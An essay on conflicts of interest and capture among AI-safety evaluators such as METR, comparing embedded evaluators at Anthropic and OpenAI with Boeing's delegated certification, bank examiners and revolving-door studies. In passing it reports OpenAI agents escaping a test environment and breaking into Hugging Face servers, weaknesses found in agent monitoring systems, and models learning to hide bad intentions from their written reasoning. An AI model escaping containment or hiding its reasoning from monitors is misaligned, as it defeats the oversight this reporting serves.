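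Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators say whether it had made major redactions.

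Reuters relied on unnamed sources, so the details of the negotiations are uncertain. But neither reply contradicts the report outright, and Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators.

The companies do have secrets worth protecting, and attackers can try to steal them through an evaluator. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own. In one, attackers stole a key to the account METR uses to access public models, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But the facts a company most wants to hide, such as how it trained a model and how fast its research is going, are often the ones an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

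An investigation at OpenAI earlier in the year showed this dependence. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examine its internal records. The two nonprofits had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

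OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They added that, when making judgement calls about the report, they had been conscious of the risk of deterring other developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. This is the first term of the worked example, with future access in place of fees. The loss would also affect other evaluators and the public, who might learn less about the next incident, so even a selfless evaluator has a reason to be gentle.

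No law settles how to strike this balance. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump and leading AI executives signed in September 2026, includes a promise of independent evaluation but no details on how it should work. In a public letter the same month, evaluators asked for control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter.

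### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, a few days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced the terms it had agreed with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argued that evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate. It also set out a three-tier system, which Reuters described as follows.

| Tier | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
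| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Information for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Their findings, without approval but subject to redactions they can publicly challenge |
| Third | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as in the second tier |

SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier.

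Six METR employees now have desks and computers at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models (the design of the networks). Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but Anthropic says it will generally try to share it when there is a strong enough reason. The six can't share what they learn even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

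Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories the two sides agreed on beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR promised that its report would describe the limits on its work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

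These terms give METR considerable freedom to publish, but they do less to reduce other forms of dependence. Anthropic chose METR and decides which evaluators move up a tier, so a first-tier evaluator that hopes for better access has a reason not to annoy the company. The newest evaluators have the least freedom and the most to gain from a good relationship with the company.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes the comparison is imperfect. Gyges points out that a bank examiner works for the government and the bank can't send the examiner home. The six METR staff have no power except to publish. Gyges also doubts that METR, with about 35 people, could keep track of a company with thousands, which would be a problem even if METR were fully independent.

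### The dismissals at OpenAI

Much of what an embedded evaluator learns comes from talking to staff, so it matters whether they feel free to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

According to Korbak, OpenAI gave its reason for the firing only verbally, citing the way Korbak had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believes the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni reported being criticised for speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied ever sharing the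 company's intellectual property. In an open letter, summarised in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three said they had followed the working norms of the time and had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They worried that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information. In a note quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. They also said they agreed with the letter's call to preserve the ability to monitor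 models and remained committed to outside assessors. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company gave no more specific reason for the firings.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published the evidence from its investigation and the researchers say they never received the details. A company is entitled to dismiss people who mishandle confidential information, and it may have good reasons to keep the particulars private. But even without knowing who was right, an employee deciding what to tell METR has reason to be more cautious, because three colleagues who dealt with outside safety groups have lost their jobs and the rule they allegedly broke is unclear.

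Korbak and Balesni also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened so far. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new weaknesses. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

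Under Apollo's public terms, a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and produce two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

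That restriction protects OpenAI from having an employee's offhand or mistaken remark published as fact. It also gives the company a say over the source most likely to reveal something missing from the documents. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on the blog thezvi, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and the choice of evaluators, but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

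### METR's critical reviews

A tester that depends on a company for access can still criticize it honestly. In May 2026, METR published a review of an Anthropic risk report. The report argued that Anthropic's models up to Claude Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim.

Part of Anthropic's case was a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. It also found that Anthropic had counted a blank answer as a "no". More fundamentally, it objected that AI could speed up research a great deal, and so become dangerous, well before it could do the research alone. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's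 evidence alone, and accepted it only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

METR had depended on Anthropic's cooperation throughout. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions that the company showed METR five passages missing from the public version of the report and answered more than two dozen questions. The updated review took account of corrections that Anthropic was expected to make, but METR kept the original review online and recommended that people read the original. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator, so in this case, at least, METR did not lose the client by giving a harsh verdict.

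METR was critical again in November, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It had spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also said that the public risk report understated the acceleration.

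Both reviews are good evidence that METR will embarrass a company it depends on, but weaker evidence of what it would do with more at stake. Both times METR agreed that the risk itself was low, so neither review gave Anthropic a reason to withhold a model. News of faster progress was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace, but it is not obviously bad news for investors.

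The November assessment also shows how much control a company keeps even without a veto. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and did so, including a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

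Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would have exposed commercial secrets and might have shown other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

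That is a serious drawback, because in the worked example the chance of exposure keeps a tester honest. In Gujarat, a technician could return to the same chimney and measure the smoke again. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat the November assessment. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the assessment's conclusions would be hard to confirm even with the data.

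Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had raised a similar concern in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" AI safety. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Evaluators therefore have to rely heavily on judgement, and Cotra thinks the field can't develop proper standards unless other people can see the evidence behind those judgements. Assigning evaluators at random would not solve this problem, because they could still be bound by the same redactions.

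## Capture through knowledge, staff and shared outlook

An overseer that takes no money from an industry may still come to share the industry's views. It may know only what the companies have told it. Its staff may admire the people they oversee, and may have worked with them or hope to in the future. These influences are harder to spot than a fee because the people they affect usually believe they are being fair.

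### Information capture

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described information capture in a 2010 article on American rulemaking. An agency that proposes a rule has to consider the comments it receives, and a court may overturn the rule if the agency ignores a serious one. Companies therefore have good reason to send in a great deal of technical material. Even if the material is honest, agency staff spend their time answering it, while groups with less money lose track of the argument and drop out. An overseer can also have the opposite problem, when a company tells it too little and it has no other source of information.

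Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for information capture in American AI policy. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information, and used language models to help extract and classify the evidence each comment cited. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence than other comments. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture.

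Citations are an imperfect measure of what worried Wagner, though, because a company can overwhelm an agency with engineering detail that cites nothing. Public comments also don't show what a developer tells officials or evaluators in private, where it holds nearly all the facts.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an evaluator working against that disadvantage. METR wanted to know whether training had put pressure on the reasoning that Anthropic's models write out as they work. A model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, which would make its reasoning a poor guide to what it will do. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

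METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to compare the two accounts, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into one model than another. Persistent questioning can correct an honest mistake, as it did here, but it would be less effective against a company that meant to mislead.

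### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, relies heavily on delegated oversight, in which a regulator lets a company's own staff do part of the official checking. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner itself. Since 2009, it has authorised Boeing to have its own employees approve designs on the FAA's behalf. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, roughly 1,500 employees did this work, supervised by an FAA office of about 45 people.

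The MAX was a new version of an old airliner, with larger engines that tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser on the tail. The first version worked only at high speed and needed two kinds of sensor reading to activate. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, let it move the stabiliser about four times as far, and left it dependent on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could force the nose down repeatedly.

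The FAA had by then handed Boeing most of the certification work on the aircraft, and it went on to delegate the safety assessment that covered MCAS. Several important facts did not reach the people at the FAA who needed them:

- In 2013, Boeing employees agreed to avoid presenting MCAS as a new function, because a new function might mean more certification work and more pilot training. One of the employees who acted for the FAA endorsed the idea.
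- In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds.
- In March 2016, shortly after Boeing approved the more powerful version, its chief technical pilot asked the FAA group responsible for training standards to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The group agreed, still believing that the software worked only at high speed.

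A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both cases a faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS, an automated flight-control system. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group. Only one of the two stood trial, and a jury acquitted him.

The Democratic majority on the House transportation committee found in its September 2020 report that at least four of the employees acting for the FAA had known about the ten-second test, and that none of them had told the agency. The report also described FAA managers siding with Boeing against their own engineers on other safety questions. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who acted for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

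In January 2020, even after the crashes, an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary called the delegation system well controlled and recommended keeping it. It argued mainly that delegation lets the regulator concentrate on the most important risks. But the regulator has to know which risks those are, and the FAA was relying on Boeing's description, which made MCAS sound minor.

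In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act for it, and companies face penalties for interfering with their work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA may not delegate approval of certain new and critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. In February 2024, an expert panel set up by the law found that Boeing had made it harder, but not impossible, for managers to retaliate against these employees.

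The FAA has since given some authority back. It renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from June 2025. That September, it let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing's staff and FAA inspectors issuing them in alternate weeks. Earlier the same month, it had proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague acting for the FAA to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, even though the colleague had found that the aircraft did not comply.

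### Examiners who live with the bank

Officials can take on an industry's outlook even when, unlike Boeing's staff, they aren't employed by a company in it. James Kwak, a law professor, explained how in a 2014 chapter on cultural capture and the financial crisis. Regulators may see people in the industry as part of their own group, look up to them as cleverer or more successful, or know them and want to stay on good terms. These influences matter most when a question is complicated and the evidence doesn't settle it, as with whether a new AI model is dangerous, because people then rely on the judgement of those they trust.

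The bank examiners to whom Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators have legal powers that METR lacks, but they often deferred to the banks anyway.

In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to work out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. Beim's confidential report described staff who deferred to the banks, were afraid to speak up and weakened their findings to reach consensus. "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in," one employee said. Some staff believed they had to stay on good terms with a bank to get information from it, although the law entitled them to that information. METR has no legal right to information from AI developers, so it has more reason to believe it must stay on good terms with them.

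Two years later, the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, and placed her inside Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings before the Fed dismissed her in May 2012. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in 2014. On the recordings, a manager presses Segarra to soften her finding that Goldman had no proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. In another meeting, officials who privately had doubts about one of Goldman's deals barely challenge the bank about it. The New York Fed denied that her findings played any part in her dismissal, and a judge threw out her lawsuit on a point of law.

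Beim relied on interviews, and Segarra chose what to record, so neither source can show how often examiners gave way or whether examiners based elsewhere would have been tougher. But both describe a similar atmosphere, and Beim's report came from inside the institution it criticised.

One common precaution is to rotate staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has normally limited its resident inspectors at American nuclear plants to seven years at one site. A shorter limit would lose useful knowledge, because an inspector needs time to learn a plant. Rotation can stop an inspector from building a whole career and social life around one plant, but if capture can set in within three weeks, as Beim's interviewee said, a seven-year limit can't do much to prevent it.

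Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs pointed out in Global Security Mag that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. METR would find even the rotation hard to copy, because it has few obvious replacements for the six people it has placed at Anthropic.

The comparison favours METR in one respect, because METR publishes its conclusions and other people can at least argue with them. Bank examiners' findings are confidential, so the public learned about the deference at the New York Fed only through an inquiry and a leak.

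### The revolving door

The "revolving door" is the movement of staff between an industry and the bodies that oversee it. The usual worry is that officials go easy on a company that might hire them. They might also be stricter, because a company in trouble with a regulator wants to hire someone who knows the rules and has enforced them well. Researchers have found evidence of both behaviors.

David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) traced the careers of American banking regulators through CVs posted online. More regulators left for private jobs in periods of intense enforcement. If banks were rewarding leniency with jobs, one would expect more to leave when enforcement was lax. The researchers thought the pattern fitted a "schooling" explanation better, in which strict and complicated rules make a regulator's knowledge more valuable. That would still give regulators a reason to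 like complicated rules. The study followed flows of workers, so it couldn't show whether any particular official had been strict.

Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal (2015) followed 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases for the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Overall, the results suggested that the prospect of a private-sector job made the lawyers more aggressive, though there were some signs of the opposite among those who left for firms that defended clients against the commission.

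Other studies support the usual worry that staff favor their future employers. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that this leniency led to worse patents. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016) studied credit rating analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. Before they moved, the analysts gave their future employers higher ratings than one would expect from other agencies' ratings.

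These findings may be compatible. A trial lawyer who wins a hard case impresses law firms across the city. A rating analyst who is generous to one company pleases that company, and hardly anyone else can tell. The effect of job prospects on an official's conduct therefore depends largely on whether the official is trying to impress many employers or one, and on how visible the work is.

Finding a flaw that a developer missed is a good way for an AI evaluator to get a job at any of the developers. But capture is still a risk, because there are only a few frontier developers, they pay far more than a nonprofit can, and much of the evidence stays secret. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) add in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that evaluators who come from AI companies may still own shares in them, because employees often can't sell their shares for some time.

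There are few agreed rules on evaluators' ties to AI companies. The AI Evaluator Forum, which NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes as an industry group, has published a standard, AEF-1, that includes a question about whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this question misses people who have just left a company, recently consulted for it or have an offer from it. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about ties from the previous 48 months.

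Bak-Coleman gives real examples of conflicts of interest among evaluators. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 was in talks with the company about a job. METR disclosed this, but the answer on the checklist was still "No" because the evaluator did not yet work there. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI. That report's checklist doesn't mention his earlier job. Goodfire, which OpenAI has engaged as an embedded evaluator, has a different kind of conflict because Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in it in 2025.

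The job talks are the most serious of these, because they match the rating analysts' case almost exactly. The assessment was unwelcome to Anthropic in several ways, so there is no sign that the talks softened it. Still, METR could have taken that person off the work. American law bars a bank's senior examiner from working for that bank for a year after leaving the regulator, and METR could ask its staff to accept a similar restriction.

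### The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic

In September 2026, after Amodei proposed METR as a suitable embedded evaluator, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The remark appears in a Townhall column, and the columnist says Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the column. Sacks and other critics point to METR's founders, staff and donors.

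METR's founders have ties mostly to other companies. According to Infobae, METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit run by Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. Beth Barnes, who led the team and now leads METR, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and later sold all her OpenAI shares to avoid a conflict of interest.

METR's staff include former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks this understates the problem. An accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated, and Gyges believes METR would probably fail such a test. Gyges also points to Holden Karnofsky, whom METR thanked in some of its early work. Karnofsky used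 to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic, and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

The donor argument reached the most people, through a post by the writer Kevin Bass that drew nearly 5 million views. Bass claimed that Anthropic shares belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund foundations that support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the claim without checking it, but cites Forbes reporting that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit, and that the stake may be as large as 0.8% of the company. A stake of that size would be worth more than $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Moskovitz says he does not benefit personally from the shares, and the head of Coefficient Giving says they did not go to Coefficient.

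A more direct funding link between Anthropic's investors and METR gets less attention. METR's list of supporters includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs donations from Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. METR's ban on donations from employees of frontier developers doesn't cover investors.

METR replies that accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority, and that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. In a policy quoted by Protos, METR says that it has never received payment for an assessment that names a company, and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". Infobae found no evidence that METR acts on Anthropic's instructions.

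Some of these ties would exist in any small field of experts. People learn to test frontier models mainly by working at the companies that build them, so an evaluator that refused to hire former employees would understand much less. People in the field also tend to know one another, and in the early years hardly anyone would pay for the work except donors who worried about AI risk. Most of METR's staff ties are of this kind, and they link it to OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic.

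Other ties are avoidable, even in a small field. An evaluator does not have to assess a company while discussing a job there, or assess a close friend's team. METR could also turn down money from people with large holdings in the companies it assesses, and its recent fundraising should make that easier.

Even an avoidable tie shows only an opportunity for bias. To show bias, a critic would need to find that METR treats Anthropic more gently than other companies on similar evidence. The closest thing to a fair comparison so far is the pair of three-week exercises in 2026 that tested how Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their own agents. According to METR, the testers found several new weaknesses at both companies. These findings don't suggest favouritism, but two exercises with different teams and systems can't rule it out.

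METR's caution makes the comparison harder. In its May 2026 report on four developers, METR tried not to invite comparisons of their capabilities or safety. It let any of them withdraw without the public knowing, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These choices probably helped persuade the four rivals to take part, but they also removed some evidence that could have cleared METR of favouring one of them.

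Another test would be whether METR's mistakes, as they come to light, tend to favor the companies it evaluates. An unbiased evaluator should be about as likely to be too harsh as too lenient. If the first two mistakes about Anthropic were both too lenient, that would be weak evidence of bias, because it would happen by chance a quarter of the time. Five out of five would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. A critic would then have to check METR's mistakes about OpenAI and Google, because a method that was too lenient on everyone would produce the same pattern.

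A quicker way would be to give the same confidential evidence to a second evaluator with different ties, and have it reach a verdict before seeing METR's. Anthropic already works with Faculty, which, according to Reuters, now belongs to the consulting company Accenture. Faculty also has a conflict of interest, because it sells its services to developers, but its conflict differs from METR's. If the two disagreed in a consistent direction, outsiders would therefore have a reason to investigate.

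## Safety rules as barriers to competitors

David Sacks's complaint that METR is too close to Anthropic is part of a larger accusation. In October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser, Sacks accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). He also said it was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was hurting startups. On this view, Anthropic supports safety rules because they work as an entry barrier, a cost or requirement that established companies can bear more easily than new competitors can.

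### The argument and who makes it

Others had made much the same charge in 2023. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that some chief executives wanted rules that would create a cartel of government-approved AI suppliers, protected from competition by startups and open-source software. A few months later Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, named the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and accused them of attempting regulatory capture.

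Sacks has since argued that testing would also cause delay. In August 2026 he attacked a proposal for a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him predicting that models would wait in line for testing, China would win as a result, and the system would become "pure regulatory capture".

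Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Complying with safety rules costs a company much the same whatever its size.
2. Large companies can therefore bear the cost more easily.
3. Large companies are asking for the rules.
4. So the rules will protect large companies from competition.

The people making this argument also have interests. Andreessen and Ng invest in startups, and LeCun worked for a company that was giving its models away. Having an interest doesn't make their argument wrong or Anthropic's warnings false.

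### Stigler's hypothesis and Yandle's bootleggers

Stigler proposed that every industry with enough political power to use the state will try to control entry. He thought a licensing requirement kept out newcomers far more effectively than anything companies could do themselves, such as cutting prices. In trucking, firms were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for federal certificates, but the number of licensed carriers kept falling while the freight they hauled kept growing.

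But Stigler also noticed that politics gives small firms more weight than the market does. When the government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used each day, while the largest received only 3.8%. So even under his theory, we should expect legislators to be lenient with small AI companies.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explained how such rules win public support. When he reviewed proposed regulations for the White House in the 1970s, he expected companies to fight the expensive ones, but found that some were afraid he might get rid of them. He compared this to support for the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol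 illegally, supported them because they shut down the competition. Politicians could help the bootleggers while appearing to side with the Baptists.

Andreessen used this comparison in his essay, and the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison explains well how sincere campaigners and a self-interested company can end up supporting the same bill, but it doesn't show whether the bill is a good one. Sunday closing may have reduced drunkenness even while the bootleggers made money, and finding out would require measuring drunkenness.

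### Meat inspection

Both sides often cite the Meat Inspection Act of 1906. In the usual account, Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants, and President Theodore Roosevelt and Congress responded by putting federal inspectors in them. The revisionist account, which goes back to the historian Gabriel Kolko in 1963, is that the big packers wanted the law.

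The meatpackers had a reason to want inspection. Germany and other European countries banned American pork around 1880, citing disease, and American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882. The packers came to see that a government stamp would reassure foreign buyers, a benefit that didn't depend on excluding competitors.

Newman (2024), in *Playing the Defense*, argues that the 1906 law nevertheless excluded smaller firms, because large firms received larger inspection subsidies while the cost of compliance drove smaller ones out of business. On Newman's account, though, the packers were mostly responding to bills that rivals and reformers had aimed at them, and they got those bills changed to their own advantage. In 1906, for example, they persuaded Congress to pay for the inspectors out of taxes instead of charging a fee for each animal.

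Small firms also tried to use safety rules as a barrier. Refrigerated railway cars allowed Chicago's packers to sell cheap beef across the country, displacing local slaughterhouses. *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (Libecap, 1991) traces the first inspection law, of 1891, partly to those slaughterhouses' fears. In 1889 local butchers lobbied twenty state legislatures to require that animals be inspected before slaughter, even for meat from another state. Chicago's packers shipped carcasses, so the rule would have shut them out.

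Newman, a fellow of the free-market Mises Institute, thinks the meat was already safe enough and that the public therefore lost. In *Understanding the Rise of Regulation during the Progressive Era*, the economist Marc Law (2024) describes contrary research by Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode. They found that the major packers often sold diseased meat, which customers couldn't easily detect, and that the government's campaign against livestock disease was worth far more than it cost. For one cattle disease, Texas fever, the benefits were between 9 and 20 times the costs. Those figures are for eradicating animal diseases and don't measure how the 1906 law affected small packers, so Newman could be right that the law hurt them even if he is wrong that the public lost.

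### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The Civil Aeronautics Board is a much clearer case of exclusion. A company that wanted to fly between states needed a certificate saying that the public needed its service, and existing airlines could argue that the service wasn't needed. Between 1950 and 1974, the board granted none of the 79 applications it received from companies to enter the scheduled airline business.

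The board had no power over flights within a single state, which allowed a rough comparison. A Senate subcommittee under Edward Kennedy published fares for similar distances in 1975:

| Route | Miles | Under the board? | Approximate fare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles to San Francisco | 338 | No | $19 |
| Chicago to Minneapolis | 339 | Yes | $39 |
| Dallas to Houston | 239 | No | $23, or $14 on evenings and weekends |
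| Las Vegas to Los Angeles | 236 | Yes | $29 |

The airlines replied that California had good weather and unusually busy routes, which probably explains part of the difference. The states weren't completely unregulated either. Southwest Airlines had to fight its established rivals in court for more than three years before its first flight in Texas. Still, the airlines inside these two states fitted more seats into their aircraft and filled more of them. The airlines regulated by the board couldn't compete on price, so they competed by offering more flights, often half empty. Passengers paid for the empty seats, but the airlines didn't make unusually large profits.

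Congress voted in 1978 to phase out the controls on fares and entry, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had enforced them, closed at the start of 1985. The Federal Aviation Administration's safety rules stayed, and they were expensive for new and old airlines alike. Yet dozens of new airlines started flying within a few years, so the safety rules clearly hadn't been what kept new companies out for the previous forty years. Many of the new airlines later failed or merged, largely because of competition from the big airlines.

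### How much a fixed cost matters

The first two steps of the argument are correct but incomplete. If complying with a safety law cost every AI developer $10 million a year, a figure invented for illustration, that would be 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion, 2% for one that takes in $500 million and 10% for one that takes in $100 million. It would be about 0.015% for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026).

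A compliance cost of 10% of revenue could decide whether a small company survives. But a company with $100 million in revenue can't train a frontier model out of that revenue anyway. The hundred thousand chips in the earlier example cost $3 billion, so a $10 million compliance bill would add a third of 1% to the cost of entering the business. Renting chips is cheaper. At $2 an hour per chip, with chips running at 40% of full speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. The compliance bill would add 7% to that, which investors would notice but which probably wouldn't deter them.

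Delay could do more damage than fees. A startup that spends $20 million a month on staff and computing would spend $60 million during a three-month wait for a test. Large companies lose more in absolute terms when a model is late, but they have other products to sell in the meantime.

Even without regulatory capture, approval systems also tend to favour experienced applicants. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models before release, acknowledges that companies with many products are likely to get faster decisions and face a lighter burden of proof. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, argues for regulating frontier developers but concedes that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that get licences.

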